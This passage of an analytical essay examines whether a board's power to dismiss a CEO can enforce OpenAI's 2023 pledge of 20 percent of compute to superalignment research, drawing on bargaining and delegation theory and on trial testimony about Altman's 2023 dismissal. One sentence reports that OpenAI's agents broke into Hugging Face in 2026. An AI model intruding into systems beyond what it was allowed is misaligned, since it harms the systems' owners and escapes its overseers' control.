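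The size of the shortfall depends on which schedule OpenAI meant. The table compares each of the three possible schedules that Kahn's source described with an allocation of 1 to 2 percent.

| Schedule | Due in the first year | What 1 to 2 percent amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent in each of four years | 20 percent | Between a twentieth and a tenth of what was due |
| 5 percent a year | 5 percent | Between a fifth and two-fifths of what was due |
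| 1 or 2 percent a year for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1 or 2 percent | About what was due |

On the slowest schedule, OpenAI would still owe between 14 and 17 percent in the final year, which ends in July 2027, and nobody could accuse it of breaking its promise before then. This reading is consistent with the published sentence, though it is hard to believe that anyone who joined the team understood the promise that way.

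The comparison is rough because the promise was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while the New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's compute during the team's existence. For 2 percent of the larger total to equal 20 percent of the July 2023 amount, OpenAI's compute would have had to grow tenfold in less than eleven months, from a starting amount that already included chips on order. Growth could therefore explain part of the gap in the table's first row, but not plausibly all of it.

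The team's own plan gives OpenAI a partial defence. The team expected to use compute heavily only late in the project, once it had an automated researcher to run. Leike told Filan in July 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was not smart enough to be much use for alignment research. He expected to need about two years to find the right techniques and three to have the automated researcher mostly finished. He also said the team still had a lot to learn about using its compute wisely. A small allocation in the first year would have been reasonable if the team had asked for little, but it asked for compute repeatedly and managers refused. The team published experiments in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

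The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever's departure from OpenAI became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", as Fortune (2024) reported, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

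Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on social media, thanking him and setting out an approach to safety that put much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical work to make later, more powerful models safe. This decision about the research portfolio went against long-horizon research. There is a serious case for it, since tests on real models can correct mistakes that theory would miss. The two executives made that case in public, and no report mentions a board vote on it.

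Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in 2026 that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve her team and disband Superalignment too, according to Piedmont Exedra. But reports from the time put the end of Superalignment in May of that year, so she may have been thinking of what remained of its work. Under cross-examination, she acknowledged that OpenAI also needed computing power to develop commercial products. McGrew and Murati had to weigh these competing needs every quarter, and a team with no product had little to offer in return for compute.

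### When the shortage began

Kahn's sources disagreed about the timing. Five said the team's difficulties getting compute worsened after November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then took him back. Leike's posts fit this account, since he wrote of struggling for compute over "the past few months". An interview with team member Leopold Aschenbrenner, summarised in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, fits it too. Aschenbrenner said that November brought personnel changes and some "reprioritization", and that OpenAI broke the 20 percent commitment, which had been important in recruiting many of the researchers. One of Kahn's sources objected that the group had been short of compute from the beginning.

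The accounts can be reconciled, since the team could have been short of chips at the start and even shorter six months later. All of Kahn's sources agree that it never got close to 20 percent. Murati's reported remark also suggests that the shortage began early. If the commitment was never realistic, the company probably wasn't meeting it in the summer of 2023.

If the shortage mainly worsened after November, the board's use of its dismissal power did affect the research portfolio, because alignment research lost its best advocate as a result. Kahn's sources trace the worsening to the loss of Sutskever, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman, then publicly regretted it and left the board. He never came back to work. Some reports had him leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said that he had no access to its work and no part in directing it. They described him as the only person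 on the team with enough influence inside the company to win arguments over its compute.

Sutskever's standing came at least partly from being a co-founder and the chief scientist, and no account describes him obtaining chips through the board. His case is therefore weak evidence that a board seat protects a research programme, and better evidence that a senior scientist inside the company can protect one.

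If the shortage was there from the start, OpenAI fell short of its promise for more than four months under a board that had legal authority over the budget and included the team's own co-leader. That would be stronger evidence that formal authority is not enough, because this board had more of it than any mission-lock body has today.

### How the promise changed after the team had gone

In the summer of 2024, a group of US senators wrote to OpenAI about its pledge to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research. The letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, asked OpenAI to describe its steps towards that goal if it still planned to meet it. The senators asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI no longer planned to do so, which meant the company could avoid giving a number by saying that it did.

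Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in writing that the company would keep its promise to give 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He added that the commitment had always been meant for safety work across the company. The next day Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20 percent to "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV, 2024).

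OpenAI was right that the 20 percent was not promised to one team alone, since the 2023 announcement and Leike's interviews both allowed for others to contribute. But Kwon and Altman also widened its purpose from superintelligence alignment to safety in general, which the announcement does not support. The announcement committed the 20 percent to superintelligence alignment and described the new team's work as an addition to existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

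Leike had told Filan that the work of aligning OpenAI's current products had already spread to many other teams and probably occupied more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. If the compute they use counts towards the 20 percent pledge, OpenAI could meet it without giving any more compute to long-horizon research.

In August 2026, OpenAI, which had paused some frontier training, said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent in compute overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This compute is used to monitor models and is unrelated to the 2023 research pledge. It does suggest that OpenAI's managers can accept a large overhead for safety when the danger is immediate, as it was after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the month before.

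### What the directors knew

There is no public evidence that any outside director learned of the team's shortfall while the team existed, or did anything about it. The people Kahn and the New Yorker describe in the dispute are managers. Leike's complaint reached Murati, and neither account reports that it went any higher.

Sutskever is the obvious exception, because he led the team until November 2023 and would have known roughly what chips it had. But no source reports that he brought the matter to the board. He collected some seventy pages of Slack messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not be running OpenAI. One of his memos listed what he saw as Altman's patterns of behaviour, and Tech Brew gives its first item as "Lying". The published descriptions of these documents concern honesty, including honesty about safety procedures, and do not mention the team's compute. Altman and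 Brockman were also directors until that November, and Brockman chaired the board, but they were running the company that was refusing the team's requests.

The remaining directors depended on what others chose to tell them. The New Yorker reports that an employee took one of them, Tasha McCauley, aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing the board. The directors would have had even more difficulty finding out that requests for extra chips had been declined.

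The directors who took over after November 2023 had less reason to investigate. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described them in June 2024 as more business-minded than their predecessors and noted that they had stood by Altman. Campbell testified that she was concerned because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience". After Leike's posts, though, the new directors almost certainly knew about the complaint, and they still had the legal authority to order the allocation. The closest thing to a response in the public record is a safety and security committee, created around the time the team ended, whose first task was to review OpenAI's processes and policies. No source says that it examined the 20 percent promise.

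The second premise therefore holds up well in this case. A vice-president and a chief technology officer helped decide how many chips the team got, quarter by quarter and request by request, and the promise went unkept even though the boards had full power to dismiss the chief executive throughout. But the case doesn't show whether Altman would have given way to a threat of dismissal, because nobody is known to have made one over compute. A director who wanted to try would first have had to say how much compute was missing, and none was if the schedule is read as allowing the slowest delivery.

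## Why a power to dismiss gives little guidance on a budget

OpenAI's directors may have made no threat over the Superalignment team's shortage of chips because they did not know about it or did not mind it. Premises 3 and 4 would explain the lack of a threat even if the directors knew and minded. According to these premises, dismissal is too crude to guide a budget, and it would do too much damage for a chief executive to take the threat seriously.

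### One instrument and many targets

Economists studied the problem behind premise 3 when governments began to plan whole economies. Jan Tinbergen, the first director of the Dutch Central Planning Bureau, treated economic policy as a set of equations. Targets are quantities a government wants to control, such as employment, and instruments are quantities it can set, such as a tax rate. His rule is that a government can reach its targets if it has as many independent instruments as independent targets. With fewer instruments, it can usually reach one target only by missing another. Tinbergen (1959) states the general point that the number of aims influences the number of means a policy needs.

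The instruments have to be independent, because two that do the same thing count as one. Government spending and interest rates both work mainly by raising or lowering total demand, so together they cannot secure both full employment and stable prices. A mission-lock body's powers overlap similarly. The OpenAI Foundation can replace the company's directors, who can replace the chief executive, but both moves only change who sets the research budget. A body limited to such moves has something close to a single instrument with two settings, keep and dismiss, while a research portfolio has hundreds of quantities to set.

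In information theory, one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so a decision to keep or dismiss a chief executive carries at most 1 bit. OpenAI's heads of research rank about 300 projects every month or two. There are 300 factorial possible orders (300 × 299 × 298 and so on down to 1), so specifying one takes log₂(300!), or about 2,040 bits. A board that expressed its wishes only through one such decision a year would need about two thousand years to convey a single ranking.

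Even that estimate is too high, since a decision that nearly always goes the same way carries much less than 1 bit. If a board dismisses its chief executive in two years out of a hundred, each year's decision carries about 0.14 bits. On the other hand, trustees don't need to rank every project. A body that only wanted to set alignment's share of compute to the nearest percentage point would be choosing among 101 values, which takes less than 7 bits.

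### A threat can carry instructions

Taken alone, the information argument fails because whoever can fire the CEO can attach a detailed demand to the threat, even a ranked list of all 300 projects. The power to dismiss is then needed only to enforce the demand, not to convey its details.

The damage a dismissal would do also matters less than it first appears, because a board can gain from threatening something it would hate to do. Thomas Schelling (1980), an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, observes that a threat, unlike a promise, has to be carried out only if it fails to change the other side's behavior. If the chief executive believes the threat, the board gets its fifth of the compute without having to dismiss anyone.

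But once the chief executive has underfunded one part of the budget, the directors must either accept the shortfall or go through a disruptive dismissal. If he expects them to accept it, the threat of dismissal gives him no reason to comply. Premise 4 therefore depends on how large a shortfall must be to make dismissal worthwhile.

### The tolerated shortfall

Suppose that a chief executive has promised a certain share of compute to alignment research and delivers *s* percentage points less. Let *v* be the value to the board of one percentage point for one year, *T* the number of years the shortfall would last if the board did nothing, *q* the chance that a successor would correct it, and *K* the cost of dismissal, in the same units as *v*. The shortfall does *v·s·T* worth of harm. Dismissal has a chance *q* of preventing that harm, so it pays only if

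*q·v·s·T > K*

The tolerated shortfall, *s\**, is the largest departure from the promise that is still too small to make dismissal worth its cost:

*s\* = K / (q·v·T)*

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for any lab. *v* is 1, so the unit is one percentage point of compute for one year. The shortfall lasts two years, and a successor has an even chance of correcting it. *K* is 15, which means the board thinks a dismissal would do as much harm as taking 15 points of compute away from alignment for a year. The tolerated shortfall is then 15 / (0.5 × 1 × 2), or 15 points. A chief executive who promised 20 percent can therefore deliver 5 percent without giving the board reason to dismiss him. If *K* rises to 25, the tolerated shortfall is 25 points, which exceeds the whole promise, so he can deliver nothing and still keep his job.

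The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Tolerated shortfall | Dismissal pays if he delivers less than |
|---|---|---|
| Base case (*v* = 1, *T* = 2, *q* = 0.5, *K* = 15) | 15 points | 5 percent |
| The shortfall would last four years | 7.5 points | 12.5 percent |
| The board values alignment compute three times as highly | 5 points | 15 percent |
| A successor has only a one-in-four chance of correcting it | 30 points | Never pays |
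| The board is only 60 percent sure that the shortfall exists | 25 points | Never pays |
| Dismissal costs 25 | 25 points | Never pays |

A chief executive can easily defend a cut by saying it will be short. If he persuades the directors that it will last only one quarter, the tolerated shortfall in the base case rises to 120 points, so no temporary cut could justify dismissing him. He can then make another temporary cut. Long-horizon research suffers most, because repeated cuts can leave a ten-year programme underfunded for much of its duration.

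Taking the mission literally does not necessarily make trustees less tolerant of a shortfall, because *K* includes harm to the mission as well as to profits. If alignment research could prevent a catastrophe, these trustees might set *v* so high that losing even one point of compute would seem to justify a dismissal. But if they expect a dismissal to scatter the lab's safety researchers, or to move its staff to a less careful competitor, they have to give that harm the same high weight. *K* can then grow along with *v*, leaving the tolerated shortfall unchanged.

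Boards also seldom judge a chief executive on one matter. Suppose the directors have other complaints that would make getting rid of him worth 10 units to them. The research shortfall then needs to add only 5 units to justify dismissal, so the shortfall they will tolerate drops from 15 points to 5. A chief executive who is already in trouble therefore has more reason to keep his research promises than one whose products are selling well, and the alignment budget can be safer in a year when the company is doing badly for unrelated reasons.

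Tinbergen's rule applies again when the board makes several demands, because it has only one penalty for all of them. The chief executive need only keep the board's total dissatisfaction below the point at which dismissing him would be worthwhile. He can choose where to fall short, and he will tend to choose the demand that is hardest to check or most expensive to meet. Long-horizon alignment research is a likely choice on both counts. The threat of dismissal therefore gives the board some control over how satisfied it is overall, but he decides which demands to meet.

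The directors therefore have a commitment problem. In the base case, a believable threat of dismissal that prevented a 10-point shortfall would save the board 20 units at no loss. Carrying out the threat after the shortfall had appeared would lose the board 15 units for an expected gain of 10. Sensible directors would want to bind themselves in advance to a dismissal they would later regret, but a chief executive who knows they are sensible will doubt that they have done so.

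### Penalties that rise with the shortfall

A power to impose only one penalty also lacks what the economist George Stigler calls marginal deterrence, the extra penalty that someone expects for doing somewhat more harm. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), he argues that penalties must increase with the seriousness of the offence, because a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take five thousand.

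In the base case, the threat of dismissal deters a chief executive from increasing a shortfall only around the 15-point threshold. A chief executive who is 1 point short loses nothing by falling 14 points short. Once the shortfall reaches 16 points and the chief executive expects the board to act, taking the last 4 points brings no further loss.

Suppose the board instead uses a small sanction, such as withholding part of his bonus or publishing the share that alignment research received. If the board loses 1 unit by imposing it, and it has the same even chance of correcting the shortfall, the board will tolerate a shortfall of 1 point, so he has to deliver 19 percent to be safe from the sanction. Even if it worked only one time in five, the board would tolerate just 2.5 points. A penalty that usually fails can still control a budget better than dismissal if the board is able to use it repeatedly.

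But a sanction that the board can easily impose may be too light to deter the chief executive. The formula covers only the board's willingness to act, and the chief executive will compare the penalty with what he gains from diverting the compute. If the chips bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, a smaller bonus may not deter him. For a schedule of penalties to be effective, Stigler requires the expected penalty to rise at least as fast as the gain, so that a larger offence never brings a larger net profit. Taking the compute back would meet that condition, because whoever diverted more would lose more, but a body needs power over the budget to do it.

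An operating board can impose small sanctions, since it sets the chief executive's pay and can refuse to approve his plans. A trust that only elects directors has fewer options. It can replace one director without much disruption, but this may still be a weak penalty because a single new director has only a small chance (a low *q*) of changing the budget.

Stigler also argues that people cannot easily enforce promises to be creative, noble or steadfast in a crisis, so they either leave them out of contracts or act only on a flagrant violation. A promise to take alignment seriously is hard to enforce for the same reason. Even a promise to give alignment research a fifth of the compute is nearly as vague if the parties have not agreed what counts as alignment research. A board that acts on a disputed figure also risks dismissing a CEO who kept his word. Stigler notes that punishing the innocent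 weakens deterrence, because obeying the rule then offers less protection.

### Demands that wear away

Some demands suit a threat better than others. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which aims to stop someone from starting something, from what he calls compellence, which aims to make someone act. A deterrent threat can be simple, because "Stop where you are" needs no explanation. A compellent threat such as "Go back" has to specify how far. It also needs a deadline, because otherwise the person threatened can delay indefinitely.

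A demand for a fifth of the compute is compellent, meaning that it requires the chief executive to act. The board has to specify what the fifth is a fifth of, when it is due and how long it must last, and OpenAI's 20 percent pledge shows how much a company can leave unspecified. The board also has to convince the chief executive that it won't demand 30 percent as soon as he delivers 20, or he gains little by complying. A demand not to close the lab's alignment programme avoids most of these difficulties, because everyone can see whether the programme still exists. The power to dismiss should therefore work better for preserving a research programme than for creating or enlarging one.

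Schelling also describes how people get round deterrent threats with what he calls salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the name back at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi said he had cut off parts of rival parties like slices of salami. Schelling's example is a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades without going any deeper, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Every commitment has some threshold below which it does not operate, and the child finds it by testing.

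In the base case, the board tolerates a shortfall of up to 15 percentage points from the promised share of compute for alignment research. A chief executive who cut that share from 20 percent to nothing would give the board a reason to dismiss him, but one who cut it to 10 percent would not. If the directors then came to regard 10 percent as normal, he could cut the remaining 10 points without giving them a reason to dismiss him. A board that still measured from the original promise would act at the second cut, so the protection depends on directors remembering a figure that the lab may have stopped mentioning years before.

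Schelling suggests that the side making the threat may recover some force by getting a reputation for honouring every commitment in detail or, failing that, for being occasionally unreasonable. A chief executive who thinks the directors might dismiss him over 5 points, against their own interest, has to be careful with all 20.

The other way is to threaten a risk of dismissal. Suppose that diverting the compute is worth 1 unit to the chief executive and that he would lose *X* units if dismissed. Schelling's analysis implies that a chance of dismissal greater than 1 / (1 + *X*) is enough to deter him. If *X* is 10, he should comply once the risk exceeds one in eleven, about 9 percent. With *K* at 15, the board's expected loss from a risk of that size is about 1.4 units.

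The directors can't create this risk just by announcing that they may dismiss him. The announcement leaves them free not to, and he will expect them to choose whichever option harms them less when the time comes. Schelling's solution is what he calls a threat that leaves something to chance, in which the person making the threat doesn't fully control the final decision. His main example is a limited war, which can turn into a general war that neither side chose. A board might hire outside lawyers to investigate the missing compute and commit to publishing what they find. Nobody could then be sure how employees, investors and state officials would respond, or whether the chief executive would keep his job.

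This is a serious reply to premise 4, because it turns a power that seemed all-or-nothing into something like a graduated penalty. The board could begin by questioning research managers without the chief executive present, then bring in lawyers, then interview possible successors, raising the risk at each step. But the board shares that risk. Schelling compares the tactic to a driver who speeds up to make an armed hitchhiker throw away his gun, and who may crash before the hitchhiker complies. The method suits a rare confrontation over something large. If the board opened an investigation every time a team lost some chips, it would soon exhaust the company, or the chief executive would stop fearing investigations.

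### What directors have to know

So far the directors have known what to demand and whether they were getting it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) examines what happens when a superior lacks this knowledge. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, and shows that a superior can have formal authority without real authority.

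In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best for them. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and then picks her own favourite. If she fails, she approves whatever the subordinate recommends, because choosing blindly could be worse. He has a recommendation to make with probability *e*, and his favourite project gives her on average a fraction α of what her own would have given. If her own favourite is worth *B*, she can expect

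*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B*

less the cost of her inquiries. Suppose that a board is informed about 5 percent of research decisions, that the chief executive is informed about 90 percent, and that α is 0.6. The board then really decides 5 percent of cases and the chief executive 85.5 percent, with nothing going ahead in the rest. The board gets about 56 percent of the value it could have had. It holds full legal authority over every one of those decisions.

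This fits an operating board, which may lawfully rewrite a research budget but rarely knows enough to do so. In the model, a superior who supervises many matters learns less about each, and one who has little time before a decision is more likely to approve it unread. Both conditions apply to a research portfolio of 300 projects in which chips can move between projects within days. Premise 3 holds in this form. The board could easily write down a ranking in 2,040 bits, but it would first have to work out which ranking it wanted.

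Trying harder to find out has drawbacks. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate who expects interference puts less effort into finding good projects. If his aims are far enough from his superior's, he may also benefit from withholding information, since she would use it to overrule him. A research head who expects the directors to take chips away from his favourite project has a reason to tell them less about it.

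Aghion and Tirole describe something close to the tolerated shortfall in their account of contingent delegation. A superior lets a subordinate act without asking but can reverse his decision later, at a high cost. She therefore overrules him only when she discovers that the loss from his decision is substantial. Their examples include the impeachment of a president and a takeover that removes a company's managers.

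They do not treat this arrangement as a failure, because it gives the subordinate more initiative than a rule of prior approval would, and gives the superior more control than if she could never intervene. A lab should tolerate some shortfall for the same reason. Research heads should be able to move a few points of compute when an experiment fails without consulting a trust. The arrangement becomes a problem when reversing a decision would do so much damage that the trust tolerates shortfalls across most of the programme.

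Reputation is unlikely to make up for this. A board could dismiss a chief executive over a modest shortfall, even if that left it worse off, so that later ones believed its threats. Aghion and Tirole describe how a superior can build a reputation for stepping in only when it matters, if she is patient and has enough subordinates. A mission-lock body oversees one chief executive at a time and may see only two or three in a decade. And if the body did gain a reputation for stepping in only when it matters, chief executives would still conclude that small cuts are safe.

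### What research on dismissals shows about the cost

Boards of large American companies rarely dismiss their chief executives. Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, estimated how costly boards must think a dismissal is to dismiss so few. In his model, directors gradually learn how able their chief executive is and replace him when the expected improvement exceeds the cost. He compared the model with departures between 1970 and 2006, using newspaper reports to identify dismissals, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine that interviewed him. About 2 percent of chief executives were dismissed each year.

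In the model, a rate this low means the average board acts as if replacing a chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million. The magazine puts the figure at $1.3 billion, of which $300 million is a real cost to the company, such as severance pay, recruitment and disruption. The other $1 billion reflects what Taylor calls entrenchment, the burdens that directors feel and shareholders don't, such as the stress of the process or the loss of a friend and ally. Both accounts attribute most of the perceived cost to entrenchment. Without it, the model predicts that boards would dismiss 13 percent of chief executives a year.

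If *K* divided in the same proportions in the base case, only about 3.5 of its 15 units would be real. Directors who felt no personal reluctance would tolerate a shortfall of 3.5 points instead of 15, so much of the threat's weakness would come from the directors' own reluctance. But Taylor found entrenchment close to zero, and even slightly negative, in the larger half of the S&P 500. The leading AI labs are closer in size to those companies, and their directors are at least as much in the public eye, so most of *K* may well be real for them.

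The low rate of dismissals does not by itself show that the threat is weak, because boards would never have to carry out a threat that every executive believed. Taylor's model is about whether boards dismiss executives who lack ability. It cannot show whether dismissals are rare because executives do not fear the board or because they obey it.

Boards may have more influence than the number of dismissals suggests. In *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen (2020) estimate that between 38 and 55 percent of departing chief executives would have stayed if their companies had done well, about twice the share that earlier studies had classed as forced out. The rate of departures that a standard method classes as voluntary rises from 6.8 percent a year among the best-performing companies to 13.7 percent among the worst. Many chief executives evidently leave because of bad results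 without being visibly dismissed. Misconduct and campaigns by activist investors add to the pressure, so that a smaller decline in performance is enough to bring about a departure.

That performance, however, is a company's stock return relative to its industry over about three years. Anyone can look that up, but few people outside a lab ever see alignment's share of compute. The pressure found in the evidence also might not suit a mission-lock body, because a chief executive who fears losing his job over the share price has a reason to move chips from long-horizon research to the next product.

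Boards can make dismissal cheaper by preparing for it. Celentano and Mello (2024), in *Why Do Firms Often Not Have a CEO Succession Plan?*, estimate that a succession plan cuts the monetary cost of replacing a chief executive by up to a third. If that lowered *K* in the base case from 15 to 10, the tolerated shortfall would fall to 10 points, and the chief executive would have to deliver 10 percent instead of 5. Yet companies had a plan in only about a third of the yearly observations from 1998 to 2018. Adopting one did not noticeably hurt profits, so Celentano and Mello conclude that the obstacle is mostly personal. Planning takes unpaid effort, and the sitting chief executive may take it as a sign that his job is at risk.

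That last effect could be an advantage for a board that wants to be taken seriously, because a succession plan works as a mild warning. But the saving depends on promoting an insider, and a board that hires an outsider gets none of it. This is awkward for research because an insider who helped set the old portfolio may be less inclined to change it. If promoting one lowered the chance of correction from one-half to one-third, the tolerated shortfall would return to 15 points and the board would have gained nothing from the plan.

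### When the threat works

A board with only the power to dismiss can still get its way on a single demand that is very important and easy to check. It could tell the chief executive not to abolish the alignment programme, or to restore a team he has just closed. He would have little room to argue over whether he had complied, and he could not satisfy the board by doing well on something else. In the base case, the board could credibly threaten to dismiss him for abolishing the programme completely, because it would lose 20 units in expectation from abolition and 15 from dismissing him. It could not credibly threaten to dismiss him for giving the programme 12 percent instead of 20.

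The threat can also work when the chief executive does not know how much the board would lose by dismissing him. Suppose he thinks any value of *K* between 5 and 25 is equally likely, so his average estimate is still 15. A shortfall of up to 5 points is safe, and every further point adds five percentage points to his chance of losing his job. If the job is worth more to him than 15 points of diverted compute, no further point is worth the risk, and he delivers 15 percent. He could have delivered 5 percent if he had known that *K* was exactly 15, so his uncertainty triples the alignment budget at no loss to the board.

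A chief executive has good reason to resolve that uncertainty. He can test the board cautiously by falling slightly short and watching for a reaction, or he can make his dismissal more damaging by ensuring that staff and investors would take his side. An actual dismissal resolves the uncertainty for everyone. If the company recovers quickly, later chief executives will take the board's threats more seriously, and if it nearly collapses, they will know how much they can withhold.

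## What it cost OpenAI's board to use the power in November 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, outsiders could see the consequences of using this power at a leading AI lab. At first they knew about the episode mainly from leaks and brief official statements. Better evidence came in April and May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Most of the people involved in the dismissal testified under oath in the case.

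### How a majority formed

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had considered removing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he made no plans because he was waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had also discussed the idea "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

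Several departures then left the board with six directors. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, worked at the company. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora. If Sutskever joined these three, they had four of the six votes.

Sutskever told the three outside directors about his concerns, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo about Altman and a similar one about Brockman. On the first page of the Altman memo, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent that memo only to the outside directors, as a disappearing email. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he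 would just find a way to make them disappear".

Much of the memo was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever took her word for several allegations, including one about why Altman had left an earlier job. He testified that it had not occurred to him to check with the other people involved. In the memo he suggested that the directors speak to some of them, including Bob McGrew, the research executive who told the Superalignment team that it could not have more chips. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had spoken to them.

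### Five days in November

On 16 November the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, as Field recounts in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They announced the decision the next day, saying only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Fortune (2023) reported that they also removed Brockman from the board and that he quit the company in protest at Altman's dismissal.

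The company's executives turned against the directors almost immediately. At one meeting, Murati and others gave them 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, or the executive team would quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. Sutskever recalls executives warning that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the company's mission. He says Toner replied that it would be consistent.

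Her answer follows from the nonprofit's purpose. If directors believe that a company is making AI more dangerous, closing it can serve humanity better than keeping it open. Sutskever testified that he could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but that he definitely did not agree at the time. Employees took the remark to mean that a director considered their company expendable, and the law firm Foley & Lardner notes that they cited it in their letter to the board.

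Over the weekend the directors also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever does not know which side proposed the merger. He opposed it, but recalls that the other directors were much more supportive and that the talks ended very quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Meanwhile, McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra's report from the trial.

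By then Murati was working to bring Altman back. The two exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, and she told him she hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could help undo the board's decision. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

Microsoft offered to hire Altman and every OpenAI employee. Field reports that within days, more than 750 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept, and that Murati's name came first. Sutskever signed on Monday.

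After Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors could still outvote him, because Altman and Brockman were off the board. Neither the staff nor Microsoft had any right to remove them. They nevertheless agreed to rehire Altman on 21 November, five days after the vote. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat (Fortune, 2024). Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined the board.

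### The directors' reasons

Toner testified that no single cause lay behind the dismissal. She described a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. McCauley agreed under questioning that six matters had contributed, in a deposition that Heath quotes in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*:

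- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He misrepresented OpenAI's safety board, which reviewed models before release, as having approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He did not tell the directors about a GPT-4 test in India that had gone ahead without a safety review.
- He did not tell them in advance about the release of ChatGPT.
- He misrepresented McCauley as having said that Toner should obviously leave the board.
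- He misrepresented the legal department as having said that another model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a safety review.

As another example, Toner said Altman had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund, though he sat on the board as a director with no financial interest in the company.

Other testimony supports parts of this account. Toner said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (*OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, Daily Journal, 2026). Murati said under oath that Altman had told her the lawyers had cleared a model to skip its safety review, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and felt bad about what he called misunderstandings.

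Three of McCauley's six matters involve safety reviews, yet Taylor said in 2024 that the old board's concerns had not been about product safety or security. The two accounts are compatible because in all three the directors objected to what Altman had told people or kept from them, and they could object to that without thinking the model itself was dangerous.

None of the reasons for firing Altman concerned how OpenAI divided its compute or which research it pursued. Sutskever's memo comes closest in a section about Jakub Pachocki, now the chief scientist. Sutskever complained that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about running the company, and he offered this as an example of lying. Murati had written to Altman in 2022 about constant pressure to change priorities and move people between projects, but she testified that her concerns were "completely management related".

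The crisis is good evidence of how much damage firing a CEO can do, but much weaker evidence that a firing over research priorities would fail in the same way. A board that fired its CEO for withholding promised compute could publish the promise and the shortfall, whereas OpenAI's directors could hardly prove a pattern of dishonesty without exposing private messages and the people who had supplied them. But a public fight over chips might alarm the product teams, who would expect to lose some.

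### What the directors lost

Murati testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). The dismissal also derailed a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Both dangers passed within days, but only because the directors gave in. The harm OpenAI actually suffered therefore understates the risk of the dismissal, because it leaves out what would have happened if they had not given in.

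The potential loss was very large compared with any research budget. OpenAI was valued at $86 billion, so a dismissal with slightly more than a 1 percent chance of destroying the company carried an expected loss of about $1 billion, roughly the value of the compute OpenAI had promised to alignment. If the chance of collapse was even, directors would have had to value that compute at about forty times its market price to justify the dismissal. A nonprofit's directors might value it that highly, but the mission would also have suffered if the staff had moved to Microsoft.

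Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats and any further say over the company. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. His return as chief executive showed later chief executives that the staff could reverse a dismissal.

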